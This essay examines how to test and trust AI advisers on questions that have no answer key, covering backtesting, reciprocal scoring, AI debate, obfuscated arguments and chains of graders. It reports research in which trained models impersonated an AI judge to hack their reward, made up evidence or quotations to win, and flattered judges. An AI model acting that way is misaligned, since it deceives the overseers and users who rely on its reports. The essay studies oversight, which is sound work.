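Nobody can run a trial on a decision that a government makes only once, but testers can use a past decision whose results they know. They give the adviser only the information available at the time, ask what it would do or what it expects to happen, and compare its answer with the record. This is much faster than waiting for the results of a new decision. The test fails if the adviser already knows the outcome, as an AI model usually does if its training text includes anything written after the decision.

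As a precaution, models are usually tested only on events after their training text ends. If a model needs to look things up, testers can save a copy of web pages on the day of the question and let it search only those. Otherwise it can easily come across later information, such as a new headline beside an old news article.

A few leaks can change a result. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses the AIA Forecaster, which had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaks in 1.65 per cent of its search results. Leaks that gave away the answers to three in every hundred questions could account for the whole lead. Since a system reads many search results for each question, leaks in 1.65 per cent of the results could affect more than 3 per cent of the questions.

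Knowledge of the outcome can affect advice in a subtler way. A modern model asked to advise Neville Chamberlain at Munich in September 1938 will probably tell him not to trust Hitler. Instructing the model to ignore everything after that month won't help much, because its training text includes decades of books on the failure of appeasement, and these affect how it weighs a dictator's promises even if it never mentions the war.

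Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on old text alone. In December 2025, a group that included researchers at the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. Such models can't draw on later text as long as their documents are dated correctly, though a 1910 novel in a 1960 edition may include a 1960 introduction. Testers can look for leaks by asking a model about later events it could only guess, such as who won a series of horse races. But these models are tiny by current standards, and far less text survives from before 1913 than a modern model learns from. Poor advice from one of them may therefore be weak evidence of how a stronger adviser would have done.

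The naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s would make a reasonable test of advice on the AI treaty. Officials could ask a model trained only on text up to 1929 how likely Japan was to abandon the limits by 1936, as it in fact did. If they repeated this for enough treaties, they could score the model's forecasts of compliance. They still would not learn whether Britain was right to sign, because nobody knows how the 1920s would have gone without a naval treaty.

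### Whether an adviser would have seen past moral errors

Tests on the past might seem to provide the answer key that moral advice otherwise lacks. Most people once accepted slavery, and almost everybody now condemns it. A tester could train a model on text from before 1750, ask whether a merchant may invest in a slave ship, and count "no" as correct. The answer was available at the time, since a group of Quakers in Pennsylvania signed a protest against slavery in 1688, but the model would have to prefer their view to the usual one.

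ProgressGym, which a team led from Peking University released in 2024, is a step in this direction. It includes 18 language models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. One of its tasks is to predict how values will change, based on how they changed in earlier centuries. But its developers made the historical models by training modern ones further on old text, so they may retain some modern opinions.

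A fair test would also need practices that people were right to keep. Suppose a tester picks ten practices that later generations condemned and thirty that they continued to accept. An adviser that condemns every established practice would be right about the ten, including slavery, but wrong about the thirty. In 1913, an adviser that instead followed the trend of opinion might have recommended sterilising people with disabilities, because many educated people who thought of themselves as progressive supported eugenics.

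The main objection is that a later consensus does not prove that a moral view is true. Opinion can change because one side won a war, or because a practice stopped being profitable. In the example, the tester marks the eighteenth-century adviser by the opinions of people in 2026. A tester from a society that had gone back to slavery would mark the same answer wrong. The test may therefore show only how well an adviser anticipates modern opinion.

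Some changes of opinion are better evidence than others of whether earlier advice was good. Defenders of slavery relied on false claims about the people they enslaved, and seldom let those people take part in the argument. A consensus that formed once the facts were better known and the victims could speak is more likely to be sound than one that formed without them. Such a consensus is also close to the standard for anyone who thinks good advice is what people would endorse on reflection. But later consensus helps least with the questions people are unsure about today, such as how to treat animals, because it hasn't formed yet.

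Future consensus may be a worse standard for judging advice than past consensus. If a billion people take moral advice from a few AI systems, those systems will have partly shaped opinion in 2060, and advice from 2026 could look far-sighted because people followed it. ProgressGym includes this feedback between people and AI systems as a separate research problem.

### Asking forecasters to predict one another

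Some questions, such as whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2100, have answers that will come much too late to use for scoring. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters on such questions by how well they predict other forecasters' answers. For example, an organiser might recruit two groups of skilled forecasters, keep them apart, and within a week pay each member according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. If that median is 30 per cent, someone who said 28 gets a penalty of (0.28 − 0.30)², or 0.0004, and someone who said 60 gets 0.09.

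This should produce accurate forecasts because the forecasters can't talk to the other group, so they need some way to guess what it will say. If they expect the others to be skilled and trying to get the answer right, their best guess is the answer that the evidence supports. The method can also score forecasts about options that weren't chosen, because nobody has to observe an outcome. For example, one group can estimate how many people would die with and without a mask mandate, and the organiser can score both estimates against the other group's.

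Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers later became known. They randomly assigned forecasters either to reciprocal scoring or to an ordinary proper score based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try as hard as ordinary scoring does, but weaker evidence about its accuracy on questions a century away, where forecasters have had less chance to learn from their mistakes and may all share the same wrong idea.

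When forecasters do share an error, reciprocal scoring gives them a reason to keep it. Suppose nearly every forecaster puts the chance of a certain disaster at 5 per cent, and one of them finds good evidence that it is 30 per cent. If she reports 30, she gets a penalty of 0.0625. If she reports 5, as she expects the others to, she gets no penalty. An ordinary Brier score would reward her for what she knows, but only after the deadline. As with the truth serum, copies of one AI model would be a poor choice of forecasters.

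The result also depends on whom the organiser chooses as the other group. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. A forecaster paid to match the specialists would therefore have reason to give a higher estimate of the risk than one paid to match the superforecasters, even if both had read the same arguments and privately agreed.

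## Debate and cross-examination

Courts have to decide what happened without an answer key, and they do it partly by letting each side attack the other's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed judging AI systems in much the same way. Two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that said the most useful true things. The judge may know far less than either system. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a system trained to win will learn to tell the truth, and a weak judge can learn it from two stronger debaters. (Goldman's novice, who watches which of two experts leaves objections unanswered, is already judging a debate of this kind.)

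Debate can help a weak judge by shrinking a large question to a small one. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498, and the judge has time to test only one number for primality. Bob, who knows she is wrong, asks how many of the primes lie below 500,000 and how many above. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then gives a figure for each half of that range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

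Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge who can only check finished answers can settle problems in the class NP, while a judge of perfectly played debates can settle those in PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They treat this as an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges aren't algorithms. In a small experiment, two systems argued about which digit a picture showed, and a program judged the debate using only the six pixels they revealed. The program's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

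### One round on the treaty

Suppose the officials set up a debate on whether to join the AI treaty. System A argues for joining and system B for staying out. In its opening case, A says that states will obey the cap because they fear being caught. B says that a state could train a larger system in secret. Both then name the same question as the one that would decide the dispute, which is whether inspectors would find a secret training site.

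B asks A which clause lets inspectors enter a site that a state hasn't declared. A cites clause 14. The official judging the round knows nothing about computer chips but can read clause 14. She finds that it covers only declared sites, so B wins.

The official has learned something true and useful about the treaty, but the verdict doesn't show that the government should stay out. Whistleblowers might expose a secret site anyway, or the government might join on condition that the others amend the clause. The round also didn't cover the patients who would wait longer for medicines.

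### One adviser, with and without questions

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system tries to convince the judge of one answer. In most experiments the researchers assign that answer, and half the time they assign a wrong one. This makes consultancy easier to beat than a real adviser, which argues for the answer it thinks best and is usually right more than half the time. In "open" consultancy, the adviser chooses its own answer.

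Cross-examination means questioning a single adviser to test its case, for example by asking for a source or asking what a principle implies. Many consultancy experiments allow some of this by letting the judge ask questions between the adviser's speeches. But a judge who knows little about the subject has to find weak points alone. In a debate, a second system that knows as much as the first also has a reason to look for them.

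### When the judge lacks information

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the text. People who saw no arguments chose the correct answer from two options 60 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for those who read a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48 and 76 per cent. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

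Khan and colleagues also made the systems more persuasive, for example by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, because the adviser improved most at defending wrong answers. The verified quotations were probably essential to the improvement in debates. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could have invented a story in which its answer was right.

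The people in that experiment had no reason to care which answer was correct. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong opinions. They asked 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half of the participants accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half doubted it. GPT-4o, with access to scientific sources, played both the debaters and the single adviser.

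Debate improved the accuracy of both groups by about seven percentage points. Questioning a single adviser helped the sceptics somewhat less than debate did, though that difference could be due to chance, and it lowered the others' accuracy from 63 to 56 per cent. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and questioned an adviser arguing for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49.3 per cent of these sessions. Cross-examination by someone who doesn't know the subject is evidently a weak defence against a confident adviser who is wrong.

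### When the judge lacks ability

A judge may have read every document that a much more capable adviser has read and still be unable to follow the adviser's reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on nine sets of questions, covering both this situation and one where the judge lacks information. When only the debaters could see an article, debate helped most of the judges, although they did best when they read the article themselves. On questions in mathematics, logic and science, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

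Debate did better than a single adviser on every kind of question. When the single adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges found it as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When one side of a debate chose its answer, judges noticed that side's mistakes much more often, though they also rejected more of its correct answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of this mixed record. One system solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better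 than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement, so a single independent critique may give most of the benefit with less work. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. It is also discouraging for moral advice, because a judge can test a claimed bug by running the program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but has no similar way to check an objection about fairness.

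*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest study with people. It had 507 participants across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". The judges lacked expertise, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with no hidden document to quote from. The table compares the three experiments with human judges.

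| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Correct answers, one adviser | Correct answers, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Scientific sources | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Expert knowledge | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The first figure in each cell is for judges who had not yet heard any arguments (a separate group in the story experiment). The gain in the newest experiment is large, but its judges ended up only about eight points better than a coin toss. They were more accurate when they were confident. After a debate, 74 per cent of the judgments made with at least 75 per cent confidence were correct. Taking a majority vote of several people who had read the same debate also improved accuracy, but letting them discuss it first did not improve it further.

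AI judges gained less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though chance could just about explain that drop. Developers who use debate in training would need far more verdicts than people can supply, so they would have to rely on AI judges for the rest.

### What debate needs when there is no answer key

The researchers could tell whether debate helped in these experiments because they knew the correct answers. On the treaty, trust in the verdict has to come from the argument that debate favours the truth. That argument has five premises:

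- One side has the better case, whoever is judging.
- The debater on that side can find what is wrong with the other case.
- The debaters can narrow the dispute to a step that the judge can check.
- The judge decides by that step, and not by style or earlier opinions.
- Training systems to win such debates therefore makes them honest.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives examples of debate topics, from solving a set of equations to choosing between two immigration policies. The judge can check a solution to the equations by substituting it into them, but has no such test for an immigration policy.

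Strategic questions usually have a better and a worse answer, but debaters can narrow them only so far. A dispute about whether inspectors would find a secret site may depend on a single clause. Whether a particular government would risk building one may depend on its record, and the judge can confirm that it broke, say, three of its last twelve arms agreements. One side will then say that AI is so valuable that the record no longer applies. No document can settle that, so the judge has to guess. Irving and colleagues recognise the general problem, noting that two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers it.

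The judge in such a case has still made progress, because a vague question about trust has narrowed to whether AI is an exception. But the verdict on that question is only as reliable as the judge's opinion.

### Disputes about values

Suppose a council must decide whether to close a village school with 11 pupils. Keeping it open costs £180,000 a year more than teaching the children in the nearest town, and closing it would mean a 50-minute bus ride each way. Two debaters agree on these facts. One argues that the money would do more good in other schools, and the other argues that a village has a claim to a school of its own. Neither has said anything false for the other to refute, so honesty doesn't give either side an advantage.

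The debaters can still narrow the dispute. If the case for closing depends on the principle that money should always go where it does the most good, the other side can ask about the expensive taxi that takes one disabled child to school. A councillor who would never cancel the taxi has to amend or abandon the principle. The judge can check this step, but only against their own convictions. A good debate about values is therefore a guided form of reflective equilibrium. A councillor who would cancel the taxi could follow the same exchange and reasonably reach the opposite verdict.

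Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, held debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions without answer keys. They asked four models for their views several times and in different words, kept only the questions the models answered consistently, and then had the models argue both sides before an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended their stated view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in the sense that insincere debaters do worse.

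A less encouraging explanation is that the judge favoured the side it already agreed with. When debaters spoke simultaneously, it gave the same verdict on a dilemma about 85 per cent of the time, regardless of who argued for which side, so its own opinion probably decided most of the debates. If the judge and the debaters had learned similar opinions from similar text, a model that argued sincerely would usually have been arguing for the judge's side too. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the judge preferred sincere arguments or ones that matched its own opinion.

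Two other results suggest that debate may not favor honesty. When the researchers described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose to defend the judge's side, a form of sycophancy. When a different AI system compared individual arguments, it rated those the models had written against their own views as clearer and more relevant than those they had written in support of them.

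### Obfuscated arguments

A debater who is right may still not be able to show where the other side has gone wrong. Beth Barnes called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. Suppose a system argues in 100 steps that a dam will survive the worst flood in a thousand years. Its opponent has good reason to doubt the conclusion, because similar dams have failed, but can't tell which of the 100 steps is false. If the opponent picks one at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of finding the false one. Otherwise the judge finds nothing wrong with the step and rules that the dam is safe.

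The system that wrote the argument may not know where the mistake is either, so questioning it won't help. The judge also can't distrust every long argument, because a correct proof that the dam is safe might take 100 steps too. As a result, the side that is right may be unable to win, and this is most likely on hard questions, where people most need help.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the dispute moves to that claim, which the prover breaks down in turn.

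In the dam example, the estimator might give each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the 100 steps are independent, the argument has a 37 per cent chance of being sound (0.99 to the power of 100), so the judge shouldn't rely on it. The prover could object that an estimate is wrong, but it would have to identify which one, so a prover that can't locate its own mistake gains nothing from having hidden it.

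The method's weakness is that small errors in the estimates can change the conclusion. In the same example, if the right estimate for each step were 99.9 per cent, the argument would have a 90 per cent chance of being sound. Whether the dam looks safe therefore depends on a difference of less than one percentage point per step, which is far too small for anyone to judge. To avoid this problem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to assume that true claims have "stable" arguments, in which small changes to the estimates make little difference to the conclusion. With that assumption, they prove that an honest debater can succeed without needing vastly more computing power than a dishonest one.

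Some arguments are stable. If a dam has three independent safeguards, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the dam has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving. Lowering each estimate to 85 per cent only reduces that to 99.7 per cent. Advice on strategy sometimes has this form, for instance when a government would benefit from a treaty under any of several plausible forecasts. But nobody knows how many true claims about strategy have stable arguments, and a long chain of predictions about how rivals will react to one another is unlikely to be stable.

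### Rewarding persuasion

Critics worry that debate, like training on user approval, could teach systems to be convincing whether or not they are right. In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues showed how quickly this can happen in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They had two small models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and rewarded them almost entirely for how much they raised an AI juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count what the models made up.

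When the juror initially put the chance of guilt at 10 per cent, the models made up about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. In one case, the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, a model told the juror that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, a claim that wasn't in the evidence. Training also made the models worse at recognising their own inventions, so some of these were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies.

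Research on people raises similar concerns. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to supply more information. They also tended to make the models less accurate, and few people check the facts they are given.

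People also cannot be relied on to recognise a falsehood. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when people had little confidence in their own answer, AI systems were as persuasive for false answers as for true ones. People who were confident of the truth were harder to mislead. But people gave only 21 per cent of their first answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those were wrong.

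The obvious reply is that these persuaders had no opponent. A defence lawyer with the same list of evidence could have pointed out every invention in the Old Bailey cases. Whether an opponent is enough depends on how well the judge can tell good objections from bad ones. Suppose half of all memos are flawed and a critic attacks every memo. Let h be the chance that the judge accepts a sound objection, and s the chance that the judge accepts a spurious one. The judge is then right about a memo with probability

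(h + 1 − s) / 2

When h is 0.8 and s is 0.3, the judge is right 75 per cent of the time. If training makes the critic more persuasive and raises h to 0.95 and s to 0.9, the critic wins far more often, but the judge is right only 52.5 per cent of the time. Persuasive skill helps the judge only if it widens the gap between h and s. Something like this happened in the experiment with the hidden stories, where verified quotations gave the honest side an advantage that grew with skill.

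In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers train a model on an AI judge's verdicts. A Google model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker AI judge decided its reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. Without an opponent, the model learned to impersonate the judge in comments within its solutions. By 60 per cent of the way through training, it did so almost every time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

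Adding a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution, largely prevented this. The judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy then held steady, which matters more than the small gain at the peak because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

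In early trials without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, whether it was right or wrong. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. With a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will usually produce systems that exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They also warn that the benefits may not carry over to value judgments, where a judge has no clear deductions to check.

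Developers could also penalise dishonest tactics directly. When Wei and colleagues did so, the models used these tactics less than half as often, but they were also less persuasive than models trained without the penalty. Training the models to recognise invented claims made them much better at it but hardly changed how often they misled the juror. The penalty worked because another system could compare each claim with the list of evidence. In a debate about the treaty, a similar check would catch an invented clause but not a false claim about what a foreign leader intends.

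### Questioning an adviser without picking a winner

A decision-maker can learn from a debate without declaring a winner. The human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gave probabilities, so a judge who found a debate confusing could stay close to 50 per cent. People who have to act on the advice may find what they learn from the questioning more useful than the probability.

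Suppose an AI adviser writes a memo recommending that the village school be closed. A councillor can ask what would have to be true for this to be a good decision, and the adviser may reply that the number of pupils must stay low, which it had taken for granted in the memo. The councillor now knows to check this, and finds that a builder has permission for 60 houses in the village.

The councillor should also get the strongest case for keeping the school, preferably from another company's system, and check whether the memo already addresses it. An adviser that writes both cases may give better arguments to the side it favours, even if nobody intends it. If the second system's main point is that a five-year-old shouldn't spend 100 minutes a day on a bus, and the memo never mentions the bus, the councillor has found a gap in the advice without having to decide who is right.

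Pressing the adviser until it backs down is much less informative. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compared how eight models responded to the same disagreement in two settings. The models were more likely to accept a rival answer when a user raised it as a challenge than when they had to choose between the two answers side by side. Detailed reasoning swayed them even when it led to a wrong answer, and so did a casual remark with almost no reasoning. These models are now old, but a councillor who asks "Are you sure?" and gets an apology still hasn't learned that the advice was wrong. It would be better to open a new conversation, present both positions without saying whose they are, and ask which is stronger.

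Often the most useful question to ask is what would change the advice. Suppose the adviser says it would keep the school open if the extra cost fell below £5,000 per pupil. With 11 pupils the extra cost is about £16,400 each, and the school would need 36 to reach the threshold. If the new houses bring 15 more children, the figure falls to about £6,900, which is still too high. Unless the councillors expect at least 25 more children, they should stop arguing about how many will move in and argue about the £5,000 threshold, which the adviser chose and no forecast can justify. A council willing to pay £7,000 per pupil to keep a school in the village would keep it open once the 15 children arrived, even if it accepted every fact in the memo.

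## Extending trust to questions that cannot be checked

No test can show whether £5,000 a year is the right amount to pay to keep a child in a village school. The councillors might still trust an adviser's figure if the adviser had earned their trust on other questions. People often trust human advisers in this way. A patient whose doctor has made several correct diagnoses may also ask the doctor whether to have another round of chemotherapy, which is partly a question about how to spend the last months of a life. Skill at diagnosis may or may not make the doctor a good judge of that.

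Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that even if AI systems can give excellent advice, society may need to do a lot of work before it can "trust, verify, and test" their claims to be honest. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by Shulman for doing this and a plan in which each generation of AI systems grades the next. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

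### Choosing an adviser by its record elsewhere

Shulman's proposal starts with several highly capable AI systems that developers have trained to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or general rules of reasoning. One system might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple principles. Developers would find out which system does best in mathematics, physical science, forecasting and other fields where they can check the answers. They would then consult that system on questions they can't check. As an argument, it goes like this:

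1. Developers can build advisers that follow different rules of reasoning.
2. Scores on checkable questions show which rules are best at finding the truth there.
3. The rules that are best at finding the truth on checkable questions are also best on the rest.
4. An adviser follows the same rules when people rely on it as it did in the tests.
5. Therefore, on questions that nobody can check, people should trust the adviser that scored best on the questions they could check.

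Suppose a farmer asks how to divide his farm between his two children. His daughter has worked on it for twenty years, while his son left at eighteen and is much poorer. Adviser A prefers simple principles, so it recommends the division that produces the most happiness, which it says means leaving more to his son. Adviser B gives more weight to intuitions about cases and says that his daughter has earned the larger share. If A gets 84 per cent of 1,000 checkable questions right and B gets 78 per cent, Shulman's proposal favours A's advice.

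Luck could hardly explain a gap that large between two advisers, but it matters more when developers compare many. If fifty equally good advisers each had an 80 per cent chance of getting any question right, the top scorer would probably still get about 83 per cent. Developers can guard against this by testing the top scorer again on new questions.

### Whether skill carries over

The proposal depends mostly on the premise that the same rules work for both kinds of question. Bentham's Bulldog defends it with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, whether or not they were good at philosophy. Yet the general intelligence it produced lets us know that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age, and that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe. No observation could confirm either belief. Carlsmith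 suggests that a lot of philosophy may be ordinary clear reasoning plus habits that have worked in other fields, such as preferring simple theories. He thinks skills from mathematics, law, forecasting and literature are probably all relevant.

Almost nobody disputes the examples about stars and the age of the universe, so we can learn little from them about hard questions. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a hard puzzle about probability, but equally clever philosophers claim to know that the opposite answer is right.

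Evidence from AI systems is thin and somewhat discouraging. *MoReBench* compared leading models' moral reasoning scores with their results in competition mathematics, coding, a broad exam of expert knowledge and a ranking by users. None of these strongly predicted moral reasoning. The models averaged 85.1 per cent for avoiding harmful outcomes but only 64.9 per cent for the logic of their moral reasoning, where one might expect mathematical skill to help most.

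This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhu and Lazar showed that the benchmark's scores partly reflect the wording of its criteria, so they will correlate less well with anything else. The comparison also included only leading models, and correlations tend to be weaker within a narrow range. For example, height doesn't predict success very well among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall.

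Tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems' abilities, suggest the same. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tried could solve. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The farmer's adviser must make similar choices, such as whether the daughter's twenty years of work matter more than the son's poverty. A single research task is very weak evidence, though. In November, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above another recent model "on verifiable tasks", but this does not show how much it had improved on other tasks.

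Nobody seems to have tested whether AI systems that forecast well also give better moral advice. Even within forecasting, skill doesn't fully carry over from one kind of question to another, as AI systems have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

Models' success at writing is poor evidence that skill transfers from checkable tasks to tasks that people judge badly. Nobody can mark an essay as right or wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can tell good writing from bad fairly reliably, so developers can train models on those judgments directly.

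The best rules might also differ in how strongly they favour simplicity. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that success on checkable questions may mostly come from finding simple theories that fit the data. A strong preference for simplicity has an excellent record in physics. In ethics, the same preference favours Adviser A's single principle over the common view that happiness, fairness and promises all matter, but nothing in the history of physics shows that morality is simple.

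### Starting intuitions

Bentham's Bulldog also raises the objection that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions, because careful thought may only make a person's beliefs more consistent. If the farmer's adviser starts with no sense that people can earn things, it could reason perfectly and still miss the daughter's claim.

Good scores wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose two advisers reason equally well, but one starts out 90 per cent sure of a theory in physics and the other only 10 per cent sure. They then see the results of ten independent experiments, each twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Each result doubles the odds, so together they multiply them by 1,024. The first adviser's odds rise from 9:1 to 9,216:1, and the second's from 1:9 to about 114:1. Both are now more than 99 per cent sure, so they will get almost the same score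 despite their different starting points.

If they disagree to the same extent about whether the daughter has earned the farm, and no experiment bears on it, they will still be at 90 and 10 per cent after any amount of careful thought. We therefore learn least about starting points from checkable questions, because the evidence makes up for bad ones. Checkable questions are most useful for comparing methods.

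Bentham's Bulldog replies that human intuitions often go wrong because of biases. For instance, people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't have this difficulty. This reply seems right for a charity choosing between a programme that saves 2,000 birds and one that saves 200,000, but it doesn't help the farmer, because neither of his advisers has made an identifiable mistake.

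A related worry is that a system that can't feel pain might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog thinks such a system would probably learn the right intuition from human writing, and that if consciousness is necessary, we should build conscious systems to do the moral thinking. But a system that learns people's intuitions about pain from their writing will also learn their prejudices.

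Bentham's Bulldog's last defence is that the proposal comes about as close to the right answers as we can get. A reader who commented on the essay at Forethought wasn't sure why anyone should think so. Even if it is true, the best available method may deserve very little trust. How much it deserves depends on the correlation, r, between advisers' scores on checkable questions and the soundness of their moral advice. If both follow a bell curve, the highest scorer of ten advisers will typically be about 1.54 standard deviations above average on the checkable questions, and its moral advice will on average be 1.54 × r standard deviations above average. That puts it ahead of about 89 per cent of such advisers if r is 0.8, but only about 62 per cent if r is 0.2. If r is zero, the developers would do no better than by choosing at random.

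Nobody can measure r for moral advice, but developers could measure something similar for other subjects. They could choose the best adviser using only mathematics and physics, then test whether it is also the best in medicine and history. If the same adviser was still the best in each new field, that would be real evidence that good rules of reasoning are general. The evidence would be incomplete, though, because developers could run this test only in fields where answers can be checked.

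### A ladder of graders

The other plan in Bentham's Bulldog's essay can do without checkable questions. Human philosophers grade AI systems' philosophical work, and developers improve the systems until they are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders mark the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, counts against the reasoning. The plan needs four premises:

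1. People can recognise philosophy that is better than any they could write.
2. Training on their grades makes AI systems better at philosophy, not just better at getting high grades.
3. Each generation of AI systems can also recognise work that is better than its own.
4. The graders' mistakes don't build up from one generation to the next.
5. Therefore, after enough generations, AI systems will be far better at philosophy than people.

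In some fields, recognising good work is easier than producing it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophy is similar, because it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good than to write as well as he did. But most of Parfit's readers came to his books after other philosophers had spent years looking for mistakes in them. The first person to read an AI system's new moral theory does not have that help. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging work of this kind, as their long-running disagreements show.

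Nobody seems to have measured this gap in philosophy, but Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that experts can judge and novices can't, and these could be adapted to measure it. First-year students and a panel of professors could read the same pairs of anonymous essays by doctoral students and professors, and pick the better essay in each pair. If the students agreed with the panel on 85 pairs out of 100, they could evidently recognise work well above their own level. If they agreed on only 55, they would be doing little better than chance, which would cast doubt on extending trust from one level of expertise to the next, even at the lowest levels. A good result wouldn't prove that professors can judge work above their own level, because nobody could supply a better ranking to compare theirs with.

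Bentham's Bulldog accepts that, at some level, recognising good work might no longer be easier than producing it, but would find it a bit surprising if the pattern stopped abruptly. The pattern could also fade gradually, in which case nobody would notice which generation had started guessing instead of recognising good work.

### Grades under pressure

Training on grades causes a further problem even if the graders are good. Wei Dai objected in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that human evaluations don't seem safe once a superhuman system is optimising against them. A grader may judge ordinary essays well but misjudge the one in a million that a powerful system has selected for being the most convincing.

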